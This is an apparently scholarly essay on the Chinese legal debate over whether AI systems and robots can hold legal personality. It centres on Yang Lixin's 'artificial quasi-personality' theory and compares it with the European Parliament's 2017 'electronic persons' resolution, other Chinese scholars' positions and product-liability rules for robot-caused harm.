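# Yang Lixin's place in the Chinese debate over legal personality for AI

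## The European Parliament's "electronic persons" and how the question reached China, 2016 to 2017

Since 2017, legal scholars in China have debated whether an AI system or a robot could have legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. The debate includes copyright but is mostly about compensation. If a machine that learns from its own experience injures somebody, someone has to be liable for the damages, and some scholars think the machine itself could be.

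Yang Lixin (杨立新), a professor of civil law at Renmin University in Beijing, proposed that intelligent robots have an "artificial quasi-personality" (人工类人格). In his view, robots resemble persons in some respects but remain things, so people and companies are responsible for the harm robots cause. The question to settle is whether this is a real middle position between those who support personality for AI and those who refuse it, such as the legal scholar Wu Handong, or just a refusal in milder terms.

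In February 2017 the European Parliament raised the possibility of making some robots "electronic persons", which became one of the main reference points in the Chinese debate. The Parliament's request was narrower than many later accounts suggest, and it makes sense only in light of the categories civil law uses.

### Persons, things and who pays

Civil law divides everything into persons and things. A person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Chinese civil law calls anyone with this capacity a civil subject. A thing is what persons own, use and answer for. In *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* (2019), a study of whether AI agents can be legal subjects, Feng Jie (冯洁) illustrates the difference with a cat. If a stranger injures the cat, its owner can claim compensation, and the owner can also transfer the cat to a friend. These legal relations are all between people, and the cat itself has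 no claim against anyone.

Legal persons include companies and many public bodies as well as human beings. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, gives temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador as further examples. He concludes that most states could create a category of legal person for AI systems, but that the arguments so far do not show that they should.

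Supporters of robot personality often argue by analogy with the company, so it matters why companies have legal personality. A company acts only through humans. Its charter determines who may act for it, and the law attributes what those people do in that role to the company. On Feng's account, separate personality mainly adds a separate pool of assets. The company's creditors are paid from that pool before the shareholders' personal creditors, and shareholders cannot withdraw their money when the company gets into trouble. In return, shareholders normally lose no more than they put in, so the arrangement serves both the people who lend to the company and the people who invest in it.

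How well the analogy between companies and robots works depends on one's theory of the company, and Chesterman sets out the main ones. If a company is shorthand for its members, the analogy fails because a robot has no members. If a company is a person simply because the state made it one, the state could do the same for a robot. Under a third theory, companies are real entities before the law recognises them, which would shift the debate to what robots deserve.

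Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. If the law treats the robot as a thing, the pedestrian sues its maker, owner or operator, and that defendant or its insurer pays. If the law treats the robot as a person, the pedestrian can sue the robot itself and collect from its assets. But a new robot owns nothing, so somebody has to give it assets first, and if they are worth less than the hospital bill, the pedestrian may have to pay the difference.

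Chesterman warns that owners and makers would have an incentive to shield themselves by shifting risk onto electronic persons. Feng compares this to a pet owner who sets aside a small sum as the pet's "own property" and tells the person it bit to claim only from that sum. To avoid this, the owner, producer or user can pay directly or set up a compensation fund, which can itself be a legal person. The law can also require them to insure, as it does with cars. Feng points out that none of these options requires the robot to be a person.

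The European Parliament was worried about the remaining case, in which the victim cannot trace the harm to any human or company.

### From the draft of 2016 to the resolution of 2017

The Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on robotics in January 2015. Its rapporteur, the Luxembourg social democrat Mady Delvaux, produced a draft dated 31 May 2016, the European Parliament's *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). Delvaux argued that existing rules cover harm that a victim can trace to a particular human, such as the manufacturer or owner, who could have foreseen and avoided it. Product liability, which requires producers to compensate for harm from defective products without proof of fault, helps in other cases, but the victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A robot that learns on its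 own might cause harm that neither set of rules covers.

In the draft, Delvaux asked whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or whether they needed a new category. The draft listed options for the European Commission to study. The last was a status of electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good any damage. Another was a fund that could take in investments, donations and payments for the robot's services.

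The committee approved a revised text on 12 January 2017, by 17 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* now proposed creating the status "in the long run". It dropped the words about specific rights and obligations, leaving only the duty to pay for damage. It also dropped the robot's income, which left an incomplete clause saying that the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation.

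A less noticed change matters more for liability. In the 2016 draft, other parties bore less responsibility the more autonomous the robot was, but in the committee's text greater autonomy increases the responsibility of the robot's trainer. The committee added that, at least for the present, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

The full European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* on 16 February 2017. In paragraph 59, it asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of all possible legal solutions, and listed six. Five concern compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who pay into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth, point (f), is a new legal category that would eventually turn the most advanced autonomous robots, if no others, into "electronic persons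 responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

The Parliament asked the Commission to consider electronic persons but did not propose creating them. It is hard to see what point (f) would have added for a victim, because the other five options already provide money for compensation. One of them also offers makers and owners limited liability without changing a robot's legal status. The Parliament's definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", which leaves out software running on a server.

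The vote was 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to *Saadikud soovivad uusi robootikat käsitlevaid õigusnorme* (2017), the Estonian version of the European Parliament's press release that day. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* gives the same figures. *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in the Parliament's procedure database, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, but the count published on the day, which the press repeated, seems more reliable.

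The resolution was not binding, but the Commission had to give reasons if it refused to follow it, as EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) explained. After the vote, Delvaux accused the liberal and conservative groups of refusing to consider what robots might do to the labour market. The plenary adopted point (f) exactly as the committee had written it.

### Europe drops the idea

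In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing point (f). They thought it overestimated what robots could do and that no existing model of legal personality would fit. They said that modelling the status on natural persons would give robots human rights such as dignity, and that the company model would not work either because humans direct a company.

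The Parliament then changed its position. In a resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI, it stated that AI systems do not need legal personality, since the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It recommended strict liability (liability without fault) and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk systems. It had kept the idea of insurance from its 2017 list but dropped the electronic person.

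Later legislation followed the same approach. In October 2024 the EU adopted a new product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces the 1985 directive that Delvaux had considered inadequate, and it addresses much of her criticism. Software, including AI, counts as a product. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume the defect or the causal link. The liable party is still a manufacturer, an importer or another business in the supply chain.

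National law still largely governs fault-based claims against owners and users. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier where AI is involved, but it dropped the proposal in 2025. No current European rule allows a robot itself to be sued.

### The question in China

Chinese writers encountered the 2017 resolution before any of this had happened, alongside other influences from elsewhere. The Chinese press took up the question within weeks of the vote in Strasbourg. In March, a commentary in Beijing Youth Daily (2017) called for a clear standard on whether AI can be a legal subject, meaning a person in law, and for legislation spelling out the rights and duties of developers, operators and users.

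In July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its national plan for AI, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders as the "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan". In a passage on laws and ethics, the State Council called for a system of tracing and accountability, and for clarity about 人工智能法律主体 and the related rights, duties and responsibilities. The phrase puts "artificial intelligence" next to "legal subject" with no linking word, so it can equally mean AI as a legal subject or the legal subjects in the field of AI, that is, the people and companies who have to answer for it.

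The surrounding text supports the second reading. The sentence opens with research into civil and criminal liability for uses of AI, and the clause about legal subjects immediately follows the demand for accountability. The State Council also wanted a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and supervision of both design and use. But the first reading remains possible, and a scholar who hoped for AI personality could take the wording as official encouragement.

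*“电子人”法律主体论* (2018), by Guo Shaofei (郭少飞), an associate professor at Henan Normal University, argues for "electronic persons" as legal subjects. It quotes the clause on its opening page and offers "electronic person" as the proper legal name for the subject the clause mentions. This relies too heavily on one ambiguous phrase in a policy document.

The third prompt was Sophia, a talking robot with a humanlike face. On 25 October 2017, at an investment conference, Saudi Arabia declared it a citizen. According to Guo, it could recognise faces and imitate 62 facial expressions but could not move about freely. Chesterman calls the grant of citizenship a gimmick and Sophia essentially "a chatbot with a face". The grant is very weak legal evidence, but it was easy to remember and came in the same year as the resolution.

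In November, an opinion piece for China Daily by the law teacher Wang Shujun (2017), *AI development carries inherent legal risks*, presented the two together as challenges to the traditional idea of a civil subject. Wang asked whether the machine alone would bear full responsibility for an injury, or whether its designer, developer, owner or user would. The article describes the European text as a motion from the Parliament's legal affairs committee "to grant" the status of electronic persons. But the full Parliament had already voted nine months earlier, and only in favour of considering that status.

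Other Chinese accounts wrongly attributed the proposal to the European Commission, which was the body the Parliament was asking to act. The mistake is easy to make in Chinese, where 委员会 means both "committee" and "commission". Even Feng, who correctly credits the resolution to the Parliament, refers in a footnote to "the EU's legal affairs committee" without saying that the committee was the Parliament's.

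Guo is more exact about the procedure. The article dates the draft, the committee vote and the plenary vote correctly, and it presents the electronic person as one of several measures to explore over the long term. Guo nevertheless counts the resolution as practical support for making AI a legal subject. As further support, Guo cites Sophia and Paro, a Japanese therapy robot shaped like a baby seal, which was entered in a household register in 2010 with its inventor listed as its father. Guo also cites a February 2016 letter in which the American road safety regulator told Google that the agency could regard a self-driving system as the "driver" under federal law.

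These are weak precedents for legal personality. The American letter answered a question about vehicle safety standards, and being a "driver" for that purpose does not make a system able to own property or liable for damages. Guo admits that such cases are few and that some are only proposals, but still thinks they show the world's three largest economies leaning towards recognising AI as a legal subject.

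Feng, by contrast, opposed personality for robots in a 2019 article, and wrote that no legal system had expressly settled the matter, with the resolution and Sophia's citizenship the only exceptions worth naming. Feng also overstated the European text, describing it as a recommendation to give robots electronic personality. Feng wrote only briefly about China, noting that it had no legislation or court practice on the legal status of robots.

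## The first Chinese positions, 2017 to 2018: limited personality, electronic persons and Wu Handong's refusal

Much of the early Chinese argument took place in one law journal, 东方法学 (Oriental Law). In 2017 it published Yuan Zeng's case for giving AI a "limited" personality. Its third issue of 2018 contained Guo's article on electronic persons, a more cautious piece by the civil law professor Wang Liming, and a survey of the positions taken by then.

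Sun Zhanli (孙占利), who teaches law at Guangdong University of Finance and Economics, wrote the survey, *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* (2018). Sun counted ten positions, though the list is uneven. One is the European Parliament's draft of 2016, another is the "electronic agent" of American e-commerce law, and a third is Aishwarya Limaye's argument that lawmakers must settle a robot's constitutional rights, such as the right to bear arms, before its liability.

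Sun groups the positions on legal personality for AI into yes, no, and yes on certain conditions. The scholars also disagree about which criteria matter. Some look for independent action, others look for a soul, a body and feelings, and others ask who controls the machine, so two of them could agree on every fact about a robot and still disagree about whether it should be a legal person.

### Limited and fictional personality

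Later writers on both sides cite Yuan Zeng's (袁曾) argument for limited personality. In Sun's summary, Yuan reasons that because AI can act independently, it qualifies for rights and duties and should have legal personality. But AI can bear the consequences of its actions only to a limited extent, so its personality must also be limited, with special rules on liability. Yuan wanted clear principles for attributing liability, compulsory insurance, human-centred supervision, and quick progress on an "AI Development Act".

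Acting independently is not enough to give a robot rights. A dog acts independently but is legally a thing, and a newborn baby has legal personality though it can hardly act at all. A robot's independence does make it harder to hold its owner liable for what it does, but compulsory insurance could deal with that problem whether or not the robot is a legal person.

Yang Qingwang (杨清望) and Zhang Lei (张磊), of Central South University in Changsha, thought "limited" was the wrong word because it suggested a human being's legal capacity with parts removed. In their view, AI is a human creation and needs a status of its own. They called this status "subordinate" (次等) in a 2017 conference paper and "fictional" (拟制) in the article *论人工智能的拟制法律人格* (2018). A legal fiction is a rule that treats something as what it is not, and many lawyers explain a company's legal personality this way. Under the proposal,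 AI would rank below humans, companies and other organisations and have only some of their capacities. For example, it could not own the copyright in what it writes.

Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei argue that existing law has a gap, citing an American case in which a program posted a death threat at a fashion show. The police traced it to a programmer, who had not known about the threat and went free. Even as they tell it, the case concerns criminal liability. A programmer who lacks the intent needed for a conviction may still owe compensation to someone the program hurts, so the case does not show that a victim would go uncompensated.

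China was compiling its Civil Code at the time, and the General Provisions it had already enacted state that all civil subjects are equal. Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei proposed amending this to say that all civil subjects "other than AI" are equal. They also proposed that manufacturers register each AI system, much as founders register a company. The certificate would state the system's purpose and who was responsible for each stage of making it, and each system would have a unique number, like the one on an identity card.

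Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei do not expect AI to own property, so they also have to explain how it could be liable. They point to feudal law, which often punished offenders physically because they had no money. The equivalents for AI would be forced reprogramming, the deletion of a function, or scrapping. For compensation, they treat the AI as an employee whose human employers pay for the harm it does at work. The AI is liable for the outcome, while humans bear the "final" liability.

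This concedes most of what opponents of personality wanted. A regulator can order the recall or reprogramming of a dangerous machine without giving it legal personality. A register can link a robot to its maker, just as number plates link a car to its owner. The European Parliament had listed a register separately from electronic persons.

### Guo's electronic person

Guo wanted a new type of legal subject alongside natural and legal persons. Guo's definition covered any machine or system that has features of human intelligence, acts autonomously and uses electronic technology. The system needs no body, so it can be software alone, unlike the European Parliament's smart robot. Guo excluded cash machines and automated share trading because they only follow steps that people have set, and left out superintelligence as too remote.

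The argument rests on precedent, history and theory. Guo takes Paro's entry in a household register to mean that the Japanese government had partly recognised the robot as a legal subject, no longer just property. But Guo mentions nothing that Paro could own or owe as a result. A better test would be whether a patient injured by Paro could claim against the robot instead of its maker, and a register entry does not show that.

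The American regulator's letter to Google at least applied real law, but only the vehicle safety standards. American e-commerce law is more relevant, and it counts against Guo's position. As Sun explains, the uniform acts of 1999 recognise "electronic agents", programs that can start a transaction or respond to one without human review. Their definition of "person" covers individuals, companies, trusts and public bodies, but not electronic agents. Guo distinguishes these programs from electronic persons as automatic but not autonomous. That distinction is fair, but the American drafters still gave legal effect to a program's actions without making it a person.

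Guo's historical argument is better. Legal personality has changed a great deal over time for humans, animals and lifeless things. Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei give the example of Rome, where full personality required freedom, citizenship and being the head of a family, and a poor citizen could lose it by falling into slavery for debt. If lawmakers have widened and narrowed the category before, they could widen it again for AI, though the history does not show whether they have a good reason to.

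Guo's theoretical argument is that existing legal subjects rest on a form of existence, certain capacities and a moral element, and that AI has all three. Guo illustrates the moral element with a self-driving car that has to choose between protecting its passenger and a pedestrian. In Guo's view, the system should answer for that choice itself, unless the moral responsibility belongs to its designers or others. Yet Guo admits that AI's self-awareness and reason are still weak, and that its responsibility remains unclear. This is a serious admission in a debate about compensation, because the new status is supposed to provide that responsibility.

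Zhang Shaoxin (张绍欣) went further still. According to Sun, Zhang argued that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, makes it unnecessary to rank human bodies above machines. Zhang also argued that intelligence cannot justify the ranking, because nobody can look inside another mind and measure its intelligence. On this view the law would raise robots to the rank of natural persons, which was much more than most Chinese supporters of legal personality for AI wanted.

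### Wu Handong and the question of control

Wu Handong (吴汉东) rejected legal personality for robots in a 2017 article on institutions and legal regulation for the age of AI. In the sentence Sun quotes, Wu writes that a robot controlled by civil subjects, meaning natural persons or groups of them, does not yet qualify for independent status. His reason, judging by this wording, is that someone who already has legal personality controls the robot, so the law does not need another subject.

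Wu treated AI mainly as a source of risk, and none of the measures he proposed requires a robot to be a legal person. Sun reports that Wu wanted both preventive measures and institutions that could respond to harm. Safety would be the central legal value, ethics would guide social norms, and technology and law together would control the risks. He recommended that China issue a national development strategy as soon as possible, draw up an ethics charter for robots, and pass a dedicated statute when the time was right.

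Sun nevertheless reads Wu's sentence as a condition, and infers that a robot no civil subject controlled might be able to gain independent status. Feng Jie cites Wu as simply denying personality. Feng's reading is logically stronger, because excluding controlled robots does not imply that uncontrolled ones qualify. But Sun says only that they might, and Wu's "not yet" (尚) does sound like a judgment about the robots of the time. In this sentence, Wu denies personality to robots under human control and leaves the status of other robots undecided.

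It is also unclear what "control" means in Wu's sentence. A robot that learns can do things nobody planned even though its owner can still switch it off. The sentence already excludes some learning robots if control means being able to predict what a robot will do, but hardly any if it means being able to stop one.

### The case that personality is superfluous

Zheng Ge (郑戈) made a simpler and probably stronger objection. According to Sun's summary, Zheng considers legal personality for robots superfluous because humans ultimately bear any liability assigned to a robot, even if it is an electronic person.

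Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei reply that a company's liability also falls mainly on human beings in the end, yet nobody concludes that its personality is pointless. They are right that Zheng's argument is incomplete. The difference is that a company's separate assets serve its lenders and investors, while a robot's would mostly protect its maker or owner.

Hao Tiechuan (郝铁川) compared AI to the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*, and humans to the Buddha and the monk who keep him in check. He argued that because humans can make and destroy AI, it is a tool that extends their abilities and has no capacity of its own for action or rights. Sun lists four more of Hao's reasons: AI cannot reason dialectically, apply principles and vague rules to hard cases, judge whether evidence is genuine, or mediate flexibly.

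These four points are reasons not to make AI a judge. They have little to do with legal personality, since a baby can do none of these things and is still a legal person. They also depend on the limits of 2018 machines, so better machines would weaken them. Hao's point about tools does not depend on how capable the machines are, and it is close to Wu's point about control.

### Between yes and no

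Yi Jiming (易继明) held that AI is neither a person nor a thing. Feng objected that civil law has only those two categories, so granting AI personality widens the category of persons and refusing it widens the category of things. A court would also have trouble applying Yi's answer, because the law has rules only for persons and things.

Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei also held that AI was neither person nor thing, but they concluded that lawmakers should give it legal personality.

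Others treated personality as a practical option. Sun reports that Si Xiao (司晓) and Cao Jianfeng (曹建峰) listed it alongside strict liability, different levels of liability, compulsory insurance and compensation funds, and wanted lawmakers or courts to weigh the interests before choosing. The American writer F. Patrick Hubbard suggested treating autonomous robots like children or animals, so that users would have a duty to watch them. Sun points out that this only borrows existing rules by analogy, without making the robot a person.

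The legal status Sun proposes depends on how advanced the AI is. Early AI can be treated as the tool it is. More autonomous robots might first hold particular rights such as copyright, which Sun regards as an indirect way of placing their work in the public domain. Robots with a fictional or "quasi-legal" personality (类法律人格) might appear in the age of strong AI (AI with human-level intelligence). The term closely resembles Yang Lixin's "quasi-personality", but Sun uses it for a possible future status, while Yang applies his to robots that are legally things. In 2018, Sun thought it was too early to legislate.

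Wang Liming (王利明), a professor at Renmin University like Yang Lixin, addressed the drafters of the Civil Code in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* (2018), on the challenges AI poses to civil law. He advised them not to make robots civil subjects in the short term. He argued that robots begin as objects of legal relations, that their algorithms determine what they do, and that they cannot yet hold rights or bear duties independently. When a robot causes harm, its creator or manager should be liable under the existing statutes on product quality and tort. Wang left open whether robots that might one day think as well as humans should be treated differently, but he asked where a robot would get the assets to pay for the harm it did.

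Wang Liming was less sure that existing law could deal with particular accidents. At a technology fair in Shenzhen in November 2016, a robot called Xiaopang (小胖, "Little Fatty") malfunctioned, smashed the glass of a display stand without any command, and injured one person. Wang thought it too simple to hold the manufacturer liable in cases like this. He argued that responsibility should lie with whoever created the program, but that several developers may have worked on it and a victim may not be able to tell which one was responsible. For driverless cars, he recommended a new kind of compulsory insurance. He wanted the Code to contain rules for AI while leaving room for the technology to develop.

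### A care robot injures a patient

Suppose a nursing home uses a care robot that learns how to lift each patient. One day it drops a patient, causing losses of 300,000 yuan. The robot has liability insurance for 200,000 yuan, and its work has earned 40,000 yuan.

Under Yuan's proposal the robot is liable as a person with limited personality, and its insurer pays 200,000 yuan. Its maker, owner or user would have to pay the premiums. Shi Guanbin (石冠彬), a law professor at Hainan University, worked out more of the details in *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* (2018), an article mainly about copyright. The owner would hold the robot's earnings on its behalf, and victims could be paid from them, preferably after the insurance money. With those earnings added, the patient would receive 240,000 yuan. To recover the last 60,000, the patient would need another defendant, such as the manufacturer under product liability.

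In Guo's version of the electronic person, the robot is directly liable and the people behind it are indirectly liable. To encourage AI development, the law limits what those people owe. If they owe no more than the 200,000 yuan of insurance, the patient is left with an uncompensated loss of 100,000 yuan.

Guo also has a care robot example, in which the robot orders expensive supplies that the patient considers a waste of money. If the robot is a thing, the patient bears the whole cost. If it is an electronic person, it can be the patient's agent, and the rules of agency determine who is bound. This is a better argument for personality than the injury case, although a statute could apply similar rules to a program without making it a person.

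Under Wu's approach, the nursing home controls the robot, so the robot has no independent status and the patient must claim against a human or a company. The sentence Sun quotes does not identify the defendant, but Wang Liming's answer, the creator or manager, fits it well. No special cap applies, so a patient who wins can recover the full 300,000 yuan. But if the home used the robot properly and nobody can prove a defect, the patient may get no compensation, as Delvaux worried in 2016.

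Under all three approaches, the money comes from the people and companies who make, own or use the robot. If the robot is a legal person, the patient can sue it too, but the claim may be capped. Under a Chinese proposal for smart cars with the same structure, manufacturers, developers and drivers would set up a fund to serve as the car's own assets. The legal scholar Feng Jue (冯珏) opposed the proposal in *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*, an article in Japanese on the assets behind liability for self-driving accidents. She argued that anyone who wants to give robots a fictional personality has to justify it.

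Shi saw no legal obstacle to personality for AI. In *人工智能民事主体资格论* (2019), a study of whether AI can be a civil subject, Shi compared a robot's compulsory insurance to a company's registered capital and considered the scheme workable. But Shi did not think China needed personality for AI soon, as long as existing law could still solve the problems, and thought the decision should depend on whether it served human interests better.

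## Yang Lixin's proposal: a quasi-personality for robots that remain things, 2018 to 2023

Yang Lixin proposed an artificial quasi-personality (人工类人格) for intelligent robots in a 2018 article in the journal 求是学刊 on their civil law status. The character 类 means "like".

*Legal Status of Intelligent Robots in Chinese Law* (Yang and Fanaei 2023), written in Persian for an Iranian journal on law and technology, sets out the whole theory. Mehrnoush Fanaei was a doctoral student at Renmin. Yang and Fanaei draw on Yang's earlier work on conjoined twins, animals and frozen embryos, but they cite the 2018 article only for the point that clear liability rules discourage people from using robots to do harm. The details of the argument should therefore be attributed to the joint paper, and some of them may be Fanaei's. The Persian name for the status is "artificial personality", which omits the 类 ("quasi-")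 of the Chinese term and so sounds as if it grants robots a fuller status.

### Body, will and social role

Yang and Fanaei identify what makes a human being a person in civil law, then check whether a robot has it. Their three criteria are a healthy human body and brain, an independent will, and the ability to play a social role. They credit these criteria to Yang's 2005 work, apparently an article on conjoined twins, where counting bodies can give a different number of persons than counting brains.

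For Yang and Fanaei, the brain matters most to personality, and a brain-dead patient has lost personality even though the body is still alive. They argue that robots don't meet the brain requirement because they consist of circuits, not cells. They give the same reply to people who expect future robots to have biological brains with as many neurons as a human brain. The reply is true of existing robots but doesn't answer a prediction about future ones.

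They are much more willing to accept that a robot can have a will. They borrow a definition from psychology, in which learning is a lasting change in behaviour, or in potential behaviour, that comes from experience. Machine learning fits this definition, and they give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which learned from its defeats. They argue that people give a robot its first will, but that as the robot keeps learning it may come to make its own decisions and even surpass human wisdom.

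Their example of a robot's social role is Sophia, which had Saudi citizenship, attended conferences and gave interviews. They admit that Sophia may be a special case, but they expect many smarter robots in the coming decades. A care robot that looks after the same patients every day would have been a better example.

Yang and Fanaei then partly retract their concession, writing that a robot's purposeful behaviour is completely different from conscious human behaviour and that people supplied all of its knowledge. If so, robots are far from having an independent will and resemble persons much less than the name "quasi-personality" suggests.

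A bigger problem is that the test describes human beings. Yuan Zeng and Guo Shaofei did not claim that robots were human. They wanted a new kind of legal subject, and companies are already legal persons without having cells or a brain. Yang and Fanaei reply that a company, unlike a robot, has a will of its own and consists of natural persons. This is a fair answer to the comparison with companies, but it makes human membership the deciding factor instead of biology. It also does not explain the legal personality of the New Zealand river, which has no members.

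### Electronic, limited and transitional status

Yang and Fanaei object to electronic personality because it hides the owner. They base their argument on an internet defamation case from 2001. Two users of a Chinese website knew each other by their screen names and met at an offline gathering. One of them later posted insults about the other, Zhang Jing, under the name "Great Leap Forward". Zhang sued, and the court treated the dispute as one between the real people behind the screen names. Yang and Fanaei conclude that a "virtual personality" is only an extension of a real one, and that the law's task is to find the person behind it.

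Yang and Fanaei treat the electronic person in the same way. Supporters had suggested registering robots so that they could pay taxes and fees and have pension funds. Yang and Fanaei say the personality would then be the owner's rather than the robot's.

The comparison works for money, because somebody has to put the assets into the robot's account, but it works less well for actions. The user behind "Great Leap Forward" wrote every insult, whereas a robot that learns can do something its owner neither chose nor expected. The European Parliament was worried about that second case.

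They argue against limited personality on the grounds that a robot can act on its own but cannot bear the consequences. Yuan's premise was almost the same, and it doesn't rule out personality by itself. A small child cannot pay for the damage it does either, but the law still treats the child as a person and makes the parents pay.

Yang and Fanaei also describe an "electronic slave" theory, which they take from an article by the German legal scholar Susanne Beck. In Roman law a slave had no rights but could act for the master, who bore the consequences. They class this theory as a middle position between granting personality and refusing it. It is very close to their own result, in which the robot acts and a human answers for it. Yang and Fanaei discuss compensation for harm but not who is bound by a robot's contracts. A rule modelled on the Roman one would settle that question, including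 whether the patient has to pay for the supplies that Guo's care robot orders.

That leaves the possibility of a third category between persons and things, which a Chinese court seemed to accept in 2014. A married couple undergoing fertility treatment had died after a car accident, and their parents went to court over the frozen embryos. The Intermediate People's Court in Wuxi, Jiangsu province, described the embryos as transitional between persons and things and gave the parents control of them. Some scholars thought this ruling had broken civil law's old division between persons and things.

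In the title of a comment he published that year, Yang called the judgment a victory of "ethics and reason", but he denied that the embryos were between persons and things. Yang and Fanaei apply the same reasoning to robots, arguing that civil law has only persons and things. Feng Jie had made the same objection to Yi Jiming.

### The highest class of things

Yang ranks things so that the law can treat a frozen embryo differently from a chair, even if both are things. He developed the ranking in a 2004 article with Zhu Chengyi (朱呈义) that argued against legal personality for animals.

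In Yang and Fanaei's account, the highest class is ethical things. It includes animals, especially wild animals and pets; plants, especially rare ones; and apparently things that come from the human body. Next are special things, which include natural forces, virtual goods on the internet, areas of sea, money and securities. Ordinary things, such as most movable goods, come last. A thing's class determines how its owner may use their rights over it and how much the law protects it. For instance, the law can forbid an owner to torture a dog.

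Yang and Fanaei put robots in the highest class because of their intelligence. They give three reasons for calling a thing a "personality". First, the name accurately describes machines that people have made and that look or behave somewhat like humans. Second, it distinguishes robots from ordinary objects. A law that treated the two alike could neither protect nor restrict robots properly, and this would eventually harm people. Third, the name reflects the robot's place at the top of the ranking.

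None of this clearly requires the word "personality". The class of ethical things already separates robots from chairs. Animals belong to the same class, and Yang wrote the 2004 article to deny them personality. A dog has cells, a brain and something like a will, so it seems to have at least as good a claim to a quasi-personality as a robot.

It is also unclear what special treatment a robot would get. The law can limit an owner's rights over a dog because the dog can suffer, and a court may treat an embryo with special care because it could become a child. Yang and Fanaei make no such argument for robots. They worry that people might misuse robots or fail to control them. They give no example of a rule that would follow from a robot's status as an ethical thing and that couldn't be written into an ordinary safety law.

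### Who pays for the harm

Yang and Fanaei want liability rules to compensate victims and discourage developers from making dangerous machines. Making the robot liable would do neither. They point out that if Sophia broke down and hurt somebody, nobody could punish it or make it pay, regardless of its citizenship. The people behind the robot are liable instead, mainly through product liability.

Under the Chinese rules, a victim can claim the full amount from either the producer or the seller. Whoever pays can then recover the money from the other if the other caused the defect. Yang and Fanaei add the designer to those a victim can claim from. Designers would normally be responsible for design defects and producers for manufacturing defects, while a seller would bear the final loss only if it was at fault for the defect.

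They cite the Tort Liability Law, although the Civil Code had replaced it on 1 January 2021. The articles they use have close equivalents in the Code:

| Rule | Tort Liability Law | Civil Code |
|---|---|---|
| The victim can choose between producer and seller | Article 43 | Article 1203 |
| The producer or seller can recover from a third party who caused the defect | Article 44 | Article 1204 |
| Producers and sellers must warn or recall when a defect appears after sale | Article 46 | Article 1206 |

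The change of statute has little effect on the scheme, but neither law lists designers separately, so a designer who is not also the producer would be liable under these rules only if lawmakers added designers to them. Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng had called for this in *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应* (2020), a study of how tort law should respond to harm from AI. They wanted designers to be liable without proof of fault, and wanted to reverse the burden of proof for design defects, so that victims would not have to show what was wrong with the design. Their proposal is structured much like Yang's and is better for victims in one respect, but it simply classifies AI as a product and needs no quasi-personality.

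Yang and Fanaei's most useful suggestion is that when a robot breaks the rules its designer set, this counts as a design defect and the designer is liable, even if the designer did not foresee the behaviour. This would help victims in many of the cases that had led people to propose electronic persons.

But Yang and Fanaei also accept a development risk defence, which lets a producer escape liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect when the product went on sale. Behaviour that a robot learns months later is an obvious candidate for this defence. They try to soften it by saying that producers should buy insurance, test more thoroughly and monitor their robots after sale. Producers must also pay if they fail to warn or recall in time once a defect comes to light, which protects later victims better than the first one.

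The patient the care robot dropped could recover the full 300,000 yuan if a court treats the bad lift as a design defect. Yang and Fanaei set no cap on the claim. If the producer proves that nobody could have found the defect, the patient may get nothing under product liability. The producer's insurance may not help, because ordinary liability insurance pays only what the insured owes. The patient could still claim from the nursing home if it was careless, since Yang and Fanaei list negligent owners among the few people who may be liable.

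Hackers count as third parties. The producer or seller compensates the victim first and then tries to recover the money from the hacker. This helps victims, who would rarely find the hacker themselves. But treating hackers this way stretches the old article 44, whose examples of third parties are carriers and warehouse keepers. They handle a product before the customer receives it, while a hacker usually attacks afterwards. If the robot's security was already poor, a court could more simply treat that as the defect.

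Yang's more recent work follows the same approach. In *地方法规自动驾驶汽车交通事故责任规则比较研究* (2025), a comparison of local Chinese rules on self-driving cars, Yang separates accidents by whether the driving system was switched on. If it was off, the "liability of the person" applies, under the ordinary rules for traffic accidents. If it was on, the "liability of the car" applies, which is Yang's term for product liability, not a liability of the car itself. He thinks lawmakers need to supplement product liability for these cases. The division resembles the one for ordinary cars, where Shen Jianbo (2024), in *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）*, a study in Japanese of accident liability in China, treats accidents involving a defective car separately from other accidents.

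Yang has also written about generative AI, but on copyright rather than legal status. In *非法利用与重复生成* (2025), Yang and Huang Lu treat AI as a tool and discuss people who infringe the copyright in pictures made with it. They distinguish using someone else's picture unlawfully from generating it again with one's own AI tool. They hold the infringer liable for fault in the first case and presume fault in the second.

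### Between Wu and the supporters of personality

Yang reaches the same legal result as Wu Handong, although his vocabulary places him in the middle of the debate. Citing Wu, Yang and Fanaei repeat his main argument that robots under human control do not qualify as independent subjects. Yang is stricter than Wu about robots that nobody controls, because he and Fanaei say that robots cannot become persons, however advanced they are.

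They give two further reasons for this. A robot is never conceived or born, and it loses its ability to "survive" whenever somebody switches it off. The first reason would apply even to a robot with a biological brain, but it assumes that a person must be born, and companies are legal persons without being born. The second is weak because the owner can switch the robot on again.

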